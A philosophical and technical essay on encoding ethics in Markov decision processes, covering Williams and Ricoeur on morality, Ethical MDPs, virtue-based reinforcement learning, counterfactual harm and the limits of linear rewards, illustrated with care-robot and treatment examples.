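Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), uses "ethical" for the whole range of considerations that bear on how to live with other people, including promises, consequences, loyalties and character. He reserves "morality" for a narrower system, characteristic of the modern West, that is built around a special idea of obligation. Taylor (2012), in *A most peculiar institution*, credits Williams with reviving the distinction, and describes the system he criticises as a sub-system that people have mistaken for the whole of ethics.

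In this system, an obligation is a conclusion about what to do, so the agent must be able to fulfil it. Obligations therefore never really conflict. If someone must do X and must do Y, they must do both, and if they cannot do both, one of the two was not a real obligation. Nobody can opt out of the system, and anyone who breaks an obligation is open to blame.

Williams gives the example of someone who has promised to visit a friend and then gets a unique chance to help an important cause at the time of the visit. They may reasonably choose the cause. But within the morality system, only a stronger obligation can excuse them from the visit, so they have to invent one, such as a general duty to help important causes on especially favourable occasions. People who think this way may need a "duty to myself" to justify doing anything they simply want to do. Williams rejects the principle that "only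 an obligation can beat an obligation", arguing that other considerations are sometimes more important.

The system also does little to account for what remains after a hard choice. On this view, if one duty outweighs another, the agent has broken no actual obligation, and any bad feeling about the neglected duty is mere regret, like regret about an accident. Williams thinks this ignores the significance of having done the thing oneself. A planner that adds up penalties for neglected duties, like the one Svegliato and colleagues designed, has a similar gap. The penalties affect which policy it chooses, but they leave it nothing to make up for afterwards unless the designer adds that to the state.

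Williams would keep obligations as one kind of consideration among others. They let people rely on not being killed or lied to, and the most serious ones should have almost absolute priority. Often the best way to ensure this is for the forbidden option never to come to mind. He is uneasy about a man who, while discussing business rivals, says that "we could have them killed" but that this should be ruled out from the beginning. By this standard, an MDP that doesn't include killing as an action is more like a decent person than an MDP that calculates a penalty for it, although the designer ruled the action out.

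One difficulty with this position is explaining what unifies the "morality system". In *A Shelter from Luck*, Queloz warns that descriptions of the system can become a list of things Williams disliked, and argues that one has to ask which human concerns it serves. Williams himself sees appeal in the system's ideal of a kind of worth that, unlike talent, happiness and success, does not depend even partly on luck.

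### Norms, aims and practical wisdom

Ricoeur (1990), in *Ethique et morale*, accepts that neither etymology nor usage requires a distinction between ethics and morality, and introduces one by convention. He uses "ethics" for the aim of a good life, with and for others, in just institutions, which he associates with Aristotle. "Morality" refers to the norms, obligations and prohibitions that claim to be universal and that constrain people, which he associates with Kant. He argues that ethics has priority over morality, that the ethical aim must still pass the test of norms, and that one may return to the aim when norms lead to conflict.

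Violence makes norms necessary. People seldom meet as equals, and whoever has power over another can use it to deceive, rob, torture or kill. According to Ricoeur, concern for others takes the form of prohibitions when such harm is possible. The care robot has this kind of power over a sleeping patient, so his view gives a hospital good reason to impose rules on the robot.

But rules can conflict. In Sophocles' *Antigone*, the heroine insists on burying her brother, while Creon, the ruler, treats him as an enemy of the city. Each identifies so completely with one duty that they cannot see the other duty. Ricoeur thinks such conflicts call for practical wisdom, in which a conviction about the particular situation outweighs the rule. The conviction is not arbitrary, because it draws on parts of the ethical aim that the norms left out.

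Purcell (2019), in *An Ethics of Recognition*, describes an objection to combining Aristotle and Kant in this way. A Kantian concludes that infidelity is not good because it is wrong, while an Aristotelian concludes that it is wrong because it harms someone and so is not good. The same claim cannot be both a premise and a conclusion of one argument, so a theory that gives neither side priority seems incoherent. Purcell argues that Ricoeur's theory succeeds anyway. One reply is that Ricoeur does not need a single argument that runs in both directions. He describes John Rawls's theory of justice as a gradual adjustment between principles and considered convictions, and aims and norms could be adjusted to each other in the same way. He also came to see aims and norms as less separate, and his 2001 revision stresses a hidden kinship between them, according to *Après la « petite Éthique » de Paul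 Ricœur (1990)* (2024).

Ricoeur, Williams and Anscombe disagree about how much of the moral code to keep. Ricoeur regards universal norms as indispensable, while Williams thinks people would be better off without the system built around them. Anscombe would abandon the vocabulary of obligation but treats some prohibitions more strictly than Williams does. If ethics is more than a code, someone still has to judge what a robot's rules leave open, but it does not follow that the robot should have fewer rules.

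### Morals and ethics in the Ethical MDP

Some researchers in machine ethics distinguish "morals" from "ethics" within the decision model, as Stojanovski and colleagues do. They build on earlier work, including *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* by Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), and Bonnet is an author of both papers. In this tradition, ethics covers both which values matter to the decision-maker and how to combine them into a just decision.

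Their *Ethical MDP* starts with a list of values. The designer marks each one as positive, negative or neutral for the agent, since obedience, for example, may be a virtue for one agent and a vice for another. The designer also marks whether each transition promotes a value, demotes it or has no bearing on it. Instead of a single reward, the agent then keeps four counts:

| | Positive value, such as generosity | Negative value, such as greed |
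|---|---|---|
| The transition promotes it | Good caused | Harm caused |
| The transition demotes it | Good repaired | Harm repaired |

"Repairing" good here means undoing it. The counts stay separate because a single total, like an ordinary reward, would hide how much good and how much harm went into it.

To choose a policy, Stojanovski and colleagues first minimize

harm caused − harm repaired + ε × harm repaired

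where ε is a number between 0 and 1. Among the policies that tie for the lowest score, they choose the one that does the most good, with a similar formula. Without the last term, a policy that caused a harm and then repaired it would score the same as one that caused no harm at all. The term makes repaired harm count slightly against the agent.

Their example compares three policies, each with three steps. The totals below ignore discounting, and the last column uses an ε of 0.1.

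| Policy | Good caused | Harm caused | Harm repaired | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Green | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Red | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Blue is best and red is worst, although red does the most good. Good matters only between policies with equal harm scores, so red would still come last if it did 300 units of good. Green and blue differ only because of ε. Both do 2 units of good, and without ε both would have a harm score of 1.

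The formula can favour a policy that causes more harm over one that causes less. With the same ε, a policy that causes two harms and repairs both scores 0.2, better than blue's score for causing one harm and leaving it unrepaired. That may be reasonable if repair restores what someone lost, but some harms cannot be undone, and the designer has to decide which transitions count as repair.

The ranking also depends on how the designer names the values. Suppose a robot can either lie to a patient or tell an upsetting truth, which causes one harm. If the list includes honesty as a positive value, the lie counts as good repaired and has a harm score of 0, so the robot lies. If the list includes dishonesty as a negative value, the lie also causes one harm, and the options tie. Stojanovski and colleagues observe in their French paper that betraying a positive value generally amounts to causing harm,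 but their formula does not count it as harm.

All values have equal weight in this model, so a small discourtesy could count as much as a serious injury. Stojanovski's *Un modèle éthique pour les MDP multi-agents* extends the model by giving values different weights and arranging them in levels of importance. In one example, Anna discovers that Bob is lying to Claire. Truth (weight 2) and privacy (weight 1) are on the top level, and loyalty is on the level below. If telling Claire promotes truth and demotes privacy to the same degree, the result is 2 − 1 = 1, so Anna should tell her. Loyalty would matter only in a tie. But Bob cares more about privacy than truth. An empathy coefficient between 0 and 1 sets how much an agent takes other people's values into account, and if Anna gives Bob's values enough weight, she says nothing.

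In the extension, demoting a positive value does count as harm, which solves the problem with honesty. However, the agent now maximizes good minus harm on each level, so enough good can outweigh a harm on the same level. The "ethics" of the original model, which always put avoiding harm first, was therefore one of several options a designer could choose.

Stojanovski and colleagues tested the original model on the self-driving problem used by Svegliato and colleagues. Their algorithm finds the actions with the lowest harm score in each state, keeps those that do the most good, and only then considers travel time. A ban on high speed reduced the task value by 25.8%, 26.3% and 34.2% on the three journeys. When the car had to follow cautious exemplars and also avoid highways and the school, the losses were 64.4%, 127.7% and 50.3%. Losses can exceed 100% because the task value is a time penalty,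 which can more than double. The ranking always leaves at least one policy, whereas a constraint may leave none. The experiment achieved its purpose of showing that the model can represent several moral theories with the same components, but it did not test whether the car makes better ethical decisions.

Their version of virtue ethics does go beyond rule-following in one respect, because the assessment depends on what the agent was trying to do as well as where it ended up. An agent that chooses the exemplar's action but ends up somewhere else by chance has only failed to do good, while one that deliberately chooses a different action has also caused harm.

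### Character as a disposition of the policy

Philosophers' interest in virtue owes a good deal to Anscombe. *Absolute Prohibitions without Divine Promises* (2010) notes that her essay is the starting point for a collection of readings on virtue ethics. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) apply virtue ethics to machines in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that rules fail in ambiguous or changing situations, and that a single reward hides conflicts between values and encourages agents to exploit imperfect measures of them. They propose treating a virtue as a disposition of the policy, a habit that stays fairly stable when incentives, partners or circumstances change.

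To measure a disposition, they start with a signal X(s, a) between 0 and 1 that indicates how far an action in a state shows the virtue. The *trait score* of a policy π is the average of this signal over the states and actions that the policy leads to:

T(π) = E[X(s, a)]

Suppose the care robot records whether each patient has taken their medicine, and X is 1 for a true entry and 0 for a false one. If 95% of its entries are true, its trait score for honesty is 0.95.

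The *retention ratio* compares this score before and after a change Δ, such as a new incentive or a different partner:

ρ = T(π after Δ) / T(π before Δ)

If the hospital starts to reward complete records and the share of true entries falls from 95% to 38%, the ratio is 0.38/0.95 = 0.4, which means the robot was honest only while it was convenient. A ratio close to 1 means only that the habit has lasted. A robot whose entries are true half the time both before and after the change has a ratio of 1, so judging whether the habit is good also requires the trait score.

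Changing the robot's incentive is an informative test only if the robot continues learning under the new incentive or can observe it and respond to it. The trait score depends on the policy and on how the world responds to it, not on the reward. If the researchers change only the reward and keep the policy fixed, the robot behaves exactly as before and the ratio is 1, whatever the robot's character.

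Stability is also sometimes undesirable. If X measures whether the robot lets patients sleep, a robot that wakes everyone during a fire has a retention ratio of 0 although it did the right thing. The designer can make an exception for fires, but then has to anticipate every other case in which a good agent would act differently. Anscombe doubts that anyone can do more than give examples of such cases. She also thought that philosophers still lacked an account of what kind of characteristic a virtue is and how it relates to particular acts. Using the trait score to measure a virtue means assuming that an average over acts is a close enough approximation.

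With discounting, the average is a weighted sum of occupancies divided by their total. On the ward, a robot with an occupancy of 3 for waking the patient and 7 for letting the patient sleep has a trait score of 0.7 for not disturbing people. A designer could therefore use the trait score as an ordinary reward, but Williams gives a reason to keep it for evaluation. Kind people usually act on thoughts such as "she needs it" or "it will stop the pain", and seldom because the act would be kind. An agent that tries to raise its own kindness score is attending to the score when it should be attending to what the person needs.

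### Learning to resemble a virtuous model

One way to train a disposition is *affinity-based reinforcement learning*, which draws the agent towards a model of virtuous conduct. The designer specifies a policy π₀, called the virtue prior, that gives the probability of each action for a virtuous agent. The agent then maximizes

E[total reward] − λL

where L is the average squared difference between its own action probabilities and those of π₀, and λ determines how much the difference matters.

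Suppose the robot makes a single entry in the patient's record, and the virtue prior makes a true entry with probability 0.9. If a false entry earns D more than a true one, the best probability of a true entry is

p = 0.9 − D/(2λ)

as long as this is between 0 and 1. The table shows what happens when the temptation to make a false entry increases and the robot learns a new policy.

| λ | p when D = 1 | p when D = 4 | Retention ratio |
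|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.97 |

A larger λ makes the habit more stable, but a large enough temptation can still overcome it. The prior can also keep the robot from improving. If true entries earned 1 more than false ones and λ were 50, the robot would still make false entries 9% of the time, because its model of virtue makes them 10% of the time.

Ghasemi and Crowley describe an earlier experiment with this method in a role-playing environment inspired by *Papers, Please*, a video game about a border inspector. Across different probabilities of arrest, the agent chose the honest action more often as λ increased, and with a large λ it came close to the frequency in the virtue prior. But the environment was very simple and had only one agent, the probability of arrest did not depend on the agent's actions, and the results were sensitive to the choice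 of λ and π₀. The experiment shows that the method can shift behaviour towards a given model, but not that the resulting habit would last in a new situation.

The rest of their programme is a proposal without experiments. They would have agents learn from imperfect exemplars, such as human demonstrations, and pass good habits on to other agents. They would give each virtue its own reward and report the trade-offs between them. They also suggest an "orchestrator" that enforces fixed rules first, then selects a virtue-based or a utilitarian policy to suit the context. They want researchers to draw on more traditions, including Confucian ideas about the duties of a role and the Daoist preference for minimal intervention. A designer might express the Daoist preference as a reward for reversible actions.

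### Numbers that a designer chose

In both designs, the agent still optimizes quantities that someone else chose. In the Ethical MDP, the designer chooses the values, the assessment of every transition, ε and the priority of harm over good. In virtue-based learning, the designer chooses X, λ and π₀, or at least the exemplars the agent learns from.

The separate counts in the Ethical MDP can also sometimes be reduced to one number. In the example with three policies, subtracting twice the harm score from the good score gives blue 0, green −0.2 and red −1, which keeps the same ranking. If red did 30 units of good instead of 3, a weight of 2 on harm would put it first, but a weight of 32 would restore the order. As with the penalties that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues calculate, a large enough weight exists for any one of these problems, and the lexicographic rule only saves the designer from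 finding it.

Ghasemi and Crowley themselves ask whether social learning, affinity-based methods and similar mechanisms can avoid turning all ethical guidance back into a single scalar reward. If these mechanisms cannot, the cause may be a structural limit of standard reinforcement learning rather than a fault in particular algorithms. Affinity-based learning, for example, subtracts λL from the reward, which puts honesty and task success on the same scale.

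A defender can reply that the form of a training signal does not determine what kind of agent it produces. People also acquire their character partly through praise and blame. Williams suggests that treating someone as a person who gives weight to ethical reasons may help to make them one. But he is describing how people bring others into a community whose members deliberate together and can answer back. Ghasemi and Crowley want virtue priors that can change as norms evolve, but in the method as tested, the agent cannot propose or object to such a change.

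## Do transition probabilities settle who caused a harm?

The first complaint against Markov decision processes was that they leave causation implicit. A small example shows that even a complete and accurate list of transition probabilities does not contain everything there is to know about causes. Whether an agent ever needs the missing information is a separate and harder question.

### Two causal models with one MDP

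Suppose an illness kills half the patients who have it, whether or not they receive a certain treatment. What happens to each patient depends on a hidden coin toss, which stands for some fact about the patient that nobody observes. Two structural causal models fit this description:

| Coin | Model A, untreated | Model A, treated | Model B, untreated | Model B, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Dies | Dies | Dies | Survives |
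| Tails | Survives | Survives | Survives | Dies |

In model A, the treatment does nothing. In model B, it saves everyone who would have died and kills everyone who would have survived. In both models, the probability of death is one half with or without treatment. An MDP records only these probabilities, so both models give the same MDP.

Suppose a treated patient dies. In model A the coin must have landed heads, so the patient would have died anyway, and the probability that the treatment was a but-for cause is 0. In model B the coin must have landed tails, so the patient would have survived without treatment, and the probability is 1. A larger trial would not show which model is correct, because under either model half of each group would die, and nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment.

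Transition probabilities are sometimes more informative than this. If 10% of untreated patients die and 60% of treated patients do, then at least 50% of patients would die if treated and live if untreated. When a treated patient dies, the probability that the treatment was a but-for cause is therefore at least 50/60, or 83%. Transition probabilities always set a range for this figure, but in the coin example the range is 0 to 1.

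### Seeing, doing and imagining

Judea Pearl's *causal hierarchy* sorts causal questions into three layers. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) apply it to MDPs in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*. *Association* is about what one can infer from watching. *Intervention* is about what will happen if one acts, such as whether a car will avoid an accident if it brakes hard. *Counterfactuals* are about what would have happened otherwise, such as whether the hard braking prevented the accident. Bareinboim et al. point out that a standard MDP summarizes the probabilities of only one layer, either association or intervention, while a structural causal model covers all three.

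Confusing even the first two layers can ruin a plan. Suppose a shop manager decides each day whether to restock, and a hidden factor influences both the decision and the day's profit. In the manager's records, the shop makes a profit on 10% of days, whatever the stock level and the decision, so an MDP built from those records rates every policy the same. But if an agent makes the decision independently of the hidden factor, one policy earns a profit on 82% of days and the opposite policy on 18%.

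An experiment can close that gap, but not the one between intervention and counterfactual. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show that even a fully specified MDP fits several causal models that disagree about what would have happened. In one of their examples, an action can lead to any of four states:

| Next state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
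|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after the actual action | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Probability after the alternative | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The actual action led to state 2. Finding out where the alternative would have led requires a mechanism that produces these probabilities. A simple one gives each state an interval between 0 and 1 as long as its probability, then draws a random number and picks the state whose interval contains it. With the intervals in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the number must have been between 0.25 and 0.5, and under the alternative action that interval belongs to state 3. With the order 1, 2, 4, 3, the same interval belongs to state 4. Both mechanisms match the MDP exactly, so no data can distinguish them.

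Oberst and Sontag find the first answer unintuitive because the alternative makes state 3 less likely and doesn't change the probability of state 2. They propose a condition called *counterfactual stability*. Under this condition, the alternative would have led to a different outcome only if it raised that outcome's probability relative to the actual outcome's. They also construct a causal model that satisfies this condition for any MDP with discrete states.

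With only two outcomes and two actions, the condition implies *monotonicity*, which means that a treatment that does not lower the survival rate never kills anyone who would have lived without it. In the coin example, monotonicity selects model A. Oberst and Sontag state clearly that data cannot test such assumptions. In medicine the assumption also has moral consequences, since it presumes that no drug saves many patients but kills a few through an allergic reaction.

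### Other people inside the probabilities

Transition probabilities also hide what other people do. If b is another person's action, the agent's transition function is an average over everything that person might do:

T(s, a, s′) = Σ P(b | s) × T(s, a, b, s′)

The sum runs over all possible values of b, and afterwards b no longer appears.

Suppose the ward robot leaves a bed rail down overnight. On one ward, no nurse checks the rail, and the patient rolls out of bed on 20% of nights. On another, the patient would roll out every night, but a nurse checks the rail and raises it on 80% of nights. The probability of a fall is 20% on both wards, but if the patient falls on the second, the nurse missed a check and may share responsibility.

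Bareinboim and colleagues deliberately set aside the identity of other agents and treat them as part of the environment. They also observe that each agent draws the line between itself and its environment differently. For the nurse, the robot is part of the environment. If both had accurate MDPs, the nurse's lapse would be a chance event in the robot's model, and the robot's lapse would be a chance event in the nurse's.

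This is harmless for prediction only as long as other people keep behaving the same way. If the nurse starts to rely on the robot and misses 60% of the checks, the probability of a fall rises to 60% and the robot's MDP is out of date. A model with a separate variable for the nurse would show what had changed. This gap is also easier to close than the one in the coin example, because a hospital can record whether the nurse checked the rail. Dividing the responsibility would still require a rule such as Chockler and Halpern's.

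### Choosing an action without assigning blame

A defender of MDPs can accept all this and reply that an agent has to decide what to do next, not who was to blame for a past harm, and that it needs to know only the effects of its actions to do so. If survival is all that matters, treating and not treating are equally good in both model A and model B, so knowing which model is true would not change the decision. Bareinboim and colleagues' own example supports this reply, because they calculate the shop's best policy from the interventional probabilities and rewards alone. An investigator can assign blame later with other tools, such as the retrospective analysis of intention in *Towards Responsible AI*.

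This is correct for an agent whose goals concern only what happens. But people may also care, before they act, whether they will cause a death. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Half of those it kills would have recovered without treatment.

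| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survives | 80% | 80% |
| Survives, but would have died untreated (benefit) | 30% | 40% |
| Dies, but would have survived untreated (harm) | 0% | 10% |

Richens and colleagues write that doctors systematically favour treatment 1. They cite no evidence for this, but the preference is easy to understand, because treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived. An agent that maximizes survival is indifferent between the two treatments.

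They define the harm of an action by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a *default action*, here no treatment:

harm = E[max(0, utility under the default − actual utility)]

Benefit is defined the same way, with the two utilities swapped. They prove that benefit minus harm always equals the gain in expected utility, which is why both treatments have a net gain of 30 percentage points. A harm-averse agent maximizes utility − λ × harm, where λ is the extra weight given to harm. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

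Penalizing risk would not have the same effect. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages an investment for Alice that has an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return $80 to her, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10. An agent that penalizes variance never chooses the trade, however much or little it dislikes risk, because the trade does not change the variance. A sufficiently harm-averse agent does choose it.

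### What the theorem on harm proves

A designer could make a death after treatment 2 count for more than a death after treatment 1. This works as long as the drugs stay the same. A patient who dies after treatment 2 had a 50% chance of surviving untreated, so an extra penalty of λ/2 for each such death gives the same scores as the harm-averse agent. Richens and colleagues' version for MDPs subtracts λ times the harm from the reward at each step. The designer needs a causal model to calculate the harm for every state, action and next state, but the result is an ordinary reward function that the agent can maximize without a causal model.

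They call an action *strictly harmful* if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Their main theorem covers every objective that depends only on the context, the action and the outcome, as an ordinary reward does. For any such objective, there is some change in how actions produce outcomes after which the objective permits a strictly harmful action, even if the agent trains again after the change.

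If the two treatments swapped mechanisms in a second hospital, treatment 1 would cause the allergic reaction and treatment 2 would never harm anyone, but both would still have a survival rate of 80%. A fixed reward would give each treatment the same expected score in both hospitals, so an agent that correctly chose treatment 1 in the first would also choose it in the second, where it is harmful. New data could not correct the agent, because the data would look the same in both hospitals. The published proof also uses two environments with identical outcome statistics but different harms.

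The theorem assumes that outcomes matter enough that, for the default action and two others, the best outcome of each is better than the worst outcome of either of the other two. This assumption would fail if, for example, a patient would rather die with treatment than survive without it.

The theorem also needs an assumption that is missing from its statement, that the agent cannot simply take the default action. An objective that rewards only the default action depends only on the action, and it never permits a strictly harmful one, since no action causes less harm than the default. If the default is to give no treatment, an agent with this objective is useless to a hospital, but the theorem as stated still covers it.

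A more serious limit is that a causal agent would have the same difficulty in the second hospital. Richens and colleagues prove that the harm-averse objective is never strictly harmful, but they assume that the agent knows the true causal model. If it learned the first hospital's model and then saw only survival rates in the second, it would have no reason to revise that model. It would need other information, such as the biology of the allergic reaction. The theorem shows that outcome statistics are not enough to avoid harm, but it doesn't show that adding causal equations to an agent makes it safe.

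Without a causal model, an agent can still calculate an upper limit on harm. The proportion of patients who die with treatment but would have lived without it cannot exceed either the proportion who die with treatment or the proportion who live without it. For both treatments that limit is 20%. An agent that assumed that harm equalled this limit would keep actual harm within any bound it set, but it could not tell the two treatments apart.

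*Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) shows when data can be used to calculate the expected value of a loss that depends on counterfactual outcomes. Assuming that no unrecorded factor affects both who receives a treatment and how they respond, the expected loss can be calculated if and only if the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each treatment's outcome. A rule that subtracts a point for every untried treatment that would have worked has this form, because it requires only the success rate of each treatment. A loss that penalizes harm does not have this form, because it depends on how often the same patient would die with treatment and live without it.

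Richens and colleagues used a model based on clinical trials of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole and found that a dose below the most effective one could reduce expected harm by 90% while reducing the drug's effect by only 2%. The 90% figure depends on how the model relates a patient's response at one dose to the same patient's response at another, which the trials could not observe.

### Objections to counterfactual harm

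Philosophers have several objections to defining harm by comparison with what would have happened otherwise. One concerns omissions. If Alice keeps her golf clubs instead of giving them to Bob, who would have enjoyed them, the simplest version of the comparison implies that she harmed him. Richens and colleagues avoid this by comparing her action with a default, which in this case is not giving him the clubs. If Alice is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over, so keeping them harms him.

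The amount of harm attributed to a person can depend on which default action their behaviour is compared with. Suppose a patient receives no treatment. If a doctor was supposed to give treatment 1, the expected harm is 30%, the proportion of patients whom the treatment would have saved. If a passer-by with no duty of care did nothing, the harm is 0. The causal model is the same in both cases, so determining the harm also requires a moral code that specifies what the person owed the patient.

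Backup causes are another problem. If Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have robbed him, he is no worse off than he would otherwise have been. Richens and colleagues can still count the robbery as harmful by holding Eve's actual behaviour fixed, so that the comparison is with a world in which nobody robs him. But this gives the wrong answer in some cases. Suppose Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In a second case, Alice cannot rescue Bob, and she painlessly shoots him before Eve can torture him to death. The same equations describe both cases, so Alice harms Bob in both if Eve's behaviour is held fixed and in neither if it is allowed to vary. Yet intuitively only the theft is harmful. Richens and colleagues conclude that these are two different kinds of harm and let the user choose between them.

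Richens and colleagues report that Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern object to this freedom, to the reliance on but-for causes, and to the role of the default. If treatment 2 is the standard treatment and therefore the default, a patient it kills has by definition suffered no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that one can choose "no treatment" as the default instead. The critics propose, roughly, that an action harms someone if it is an actual cause of their being below some default level of well-being and another action could have led to something better.

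This alternative includes every available action in the comparison, which gives both treatments the same harm. A patient who dies after treatment 1 would have survived treatment 2 unless they were allergic to it, so the harm is 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%. A patient who dies after treatment 2 would have had an 80% chance of surviving with treatment 1, so the harm is again 16%. This standard is sensible only for a doctor who can find out in advance which drug will work for each patient.

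Richens and colleagues also argue that being an actual cause of a bad outcome is not enough for harm. In their example, a soldier is drowning and an officer doesn't try to rescue him. An enemy sniper then shoots the soldier, but a second sniper would have shot him if the officer had tried. The alternative definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier, because a rescue would have succeeded if one holds fixed that the second sniper did not shoot. The officer may have failed in his duty, but the soldier would have died either way. Both definitions require moral assumptions, since Richens and colleagues have to choose a default action and the alternative needs a default level of well-being.

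### When a larger state helps

State augmentation closes the causal gap when people can observe and record the factor that decides the outcome. If the state includes the coin, each action has only one possible result in each state, and models A and B become different MDPs. The result of the other action in the same state is what would have happened otherwise. If people discover the factor only afterwards, for example in an autopsy, they can't use it to improve the choice, but they can still use it to determine whether the treatment was a but-for cause, provided that the treatment did not change the factor.

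Recording the factor beforehand can also remove the conflict between survival and harm. Suppose the hospital can test for the allergy to treatment 2. It can give treatment 2 to the 80% of patients who are not allergic, all of whom survive, and treatment 1 to the rest, of whom 80% survive. The survival rate rises from 80% to 96%, and nobody dies who would have lived untreated. An agent that maximizes survival would find this policy even without a concept of harm.

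Leaving a recorded fact out of an MDP's state can be dangerous. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hid their glucose levels and diabetes status from a reinforcement learning agent. Standard evaluation methods rated the agent's policy above the one actually used to treat the patients, although the agent's policy was worse. The researchers then used their causal model to look for patients who had died but who, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. About 10% of all the patients fit this description. One such patient's chart showed dangerously low glucose at times when the new policy would have stopped treatment. The causal model was as overoptimistic as the MDP it came from, but it helped a human reader choose which charts to check. Adding glucose to the state would address the problem.

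If nobody ever observes the deciding factor, adding more history to the state does not usually help. Even if the state included every earlier patient's treatment and outcome, models A and B would still predict the same deaths. If there is no such factor, and chance decides the outcome only as it happens, there may be no fact about what would have happened otherwise.

A patient's own history can sometimes stand in for the missing factor. Suppose the illness causes a headache instead of death, the coin represents a permanent trait, and a doctor treats the patient on Monday but not on Tuesday. Under model A the patient has a headache on both days or on neither, and under model B on exactly one of them, so the doctor can tell from the record which model is true. This would not work if the trait changed randomly from day to day, or if the outcome were death, because a patient who died on Monday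 could not be observed on Tuesday.

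## Which moral demands escape linear rewards and constraints?

The second complaint against Markov decision processes is that some moral demands are not linear. An expected return is a weighted sum of occupancies, and so is the expected cost that a constrained MDP limits, so neither can express a demand that no weighted sum captures. But "non-linear" can refer to three different things:

- *Conditions that combine occupancies in some other way.* A hospital may want its robot to treat two patients with equal probability, however often it sees each of them.
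- *Conditions on the history.* The robot may have to give the second patient whatever it gave the first.
- *Considerations that nobody may trade off.* The hospital may hold that no amount of convenience justifies any extra risk to life.

Adding memory to the state takes care of most conditions on the history. The other two are harder.

### Two patients and one reward

Suppose a robot visits Ann and then Ben every evening, and its actions don't change how often it sees them. On each visit, it gives or withholds a treatment. The hospital accepts either choice as long as the robot makes the same choice for both patients. The state records only which patient the robot is visiting.

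Let d_A and d_B be the discounted numbers of visits to Ann and Ben, and let r be the reward. There are four deterministic policies:

| Ann | Ben | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Give | Give | d_A r(Ann, give) + d_B r(Ben, give) |
| Withhold | Withhold | d_A r(Ann, withhold) + d_B r(Ben, withhold) |
| Give | Withhold | d_A r(Ann, give) + d_B r(Ben, withhold) |
| Withhold | Give | d_A r(Ann, withhold) + d_B r(Ben, give) |

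The values of the two equal policies add up to the same total as those of the two unequal policies, because both totals contain the same four terms. Suppose some reward makes both equal policies optimal, with a value of v each. The values of the unequal policies then add up to 2v and neither can exceed v, so both are v and the unequal policies are optimal too. So no reward makes only the two equal policies optimal. Even if the equal policies differ in value, they can't each beat both unequal ones, because their total would then be larger than the unequal policies' total.

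*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* describes the opposite case, in which an agent with two actions must take a different one in each of two states. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal.

A designer can still get equal treatment despite the proof. If it is acceptable for the robot always to give the treatment, a reward for giving it is enough. The problem is harder when the choice between giving and withholding should depend on something else. Suppose the treatment benefits Ann by 3 in total and harms Ben by 2. Without the demand for equality, the robot would treat only Ann. With it, treating both is best, because the net benefit is 3 − 2 = 1, compared with 0 for treating neither. If the harm to Ben rises to 4, treating neither is best. A designer could work this out and write a reward to match, but would have to do so again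 whenever the numbers changed.

### Equal probabilities without equal treatment

A separate constraint seems a better tool here. If x stands for an occupancy, the robot treats Ann and Ben with equal probability when

x(Ann, give) / d_A = x(Ben, give) / d_B

The robot cannot change d_A and d_B, so they are constants and the constraint is linear. If it is the only constraint, the return is linear in the shared probability. The best probability is then 0 or 1 (unless every probability gives the same return), and the robot actually treats both patients alike.

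A second limit can spoil this. Suppose the supply of the drug covers half the visits on average. The best memoryless policy may then be to treat each patient with probability 0.5. The robot decides separately for Ann and Ben, so on half the evenings it treats only one of them. If it treats each with probability p, this happens on a proportion 2p(1 − p) of evenings, which is still 18% when p is 0.9.

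The problem disappears if the state during the visit to Ben includes what Ann received. The designer can then use linear constraints to require two occupancies to be zero: withholding from Ben after giving to Ann, and giving to Ben after withholding from Ann. The robot now chooses at random once, for Ann, and does the same for Ben, which uses no more of the drug. With this memory in the state, an ordinary reward can also express the demand. If each mismatch has a reward of -1 and everything else has a reward of 0, the optimal policies are exactly those that never produce a mismatch. Bowling and colleagues report that a simple way of constructing states also resolves the mirror-image case.

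The robot needs little extra memory. Even on a ward of thirty patients, it has to remember only one decision, because everyone must get what the first patient got.

### When the policy changes who needs a visit

The constraint on probabilities was linear only because the robot could not affect how often it saw each patient. Suppose instead that patients call the robot. After it gives a treatment, the next call comes from Ann five times in six. After it withholds one, the next call comes from Ben five times in six. The first call is equally likely to come from either. With a discount factor of 0.9, there are again ten discounted visits in total:

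| | Ann, give | Ann, withhold | Ben, give | Ben, withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Always withhold | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Average of the two | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The first two policies treat Ann and Ben with equal probability. A memoryless robot with the occupancies in the last row treats Ann 80% of the time and Ben 20% of the time. Linear limits that allow the first two rows also allow their average, so the demand is non-linear, like the rule about always or never waking the patient. Written out, the condition is

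x(Ann, give) × x(Ben, withhold) = x(Ben, give) × x(Ann, withhold)

which multiplies occupancies.

The last row also fits a robot that tosses a coin at the start and then either always gives the treatment or always withholds it, so it never favours anyone. This robot has the same occupancies as the one that favours Ann at every visit, so a designer who cares about the difference has to include the coin toss in the state.

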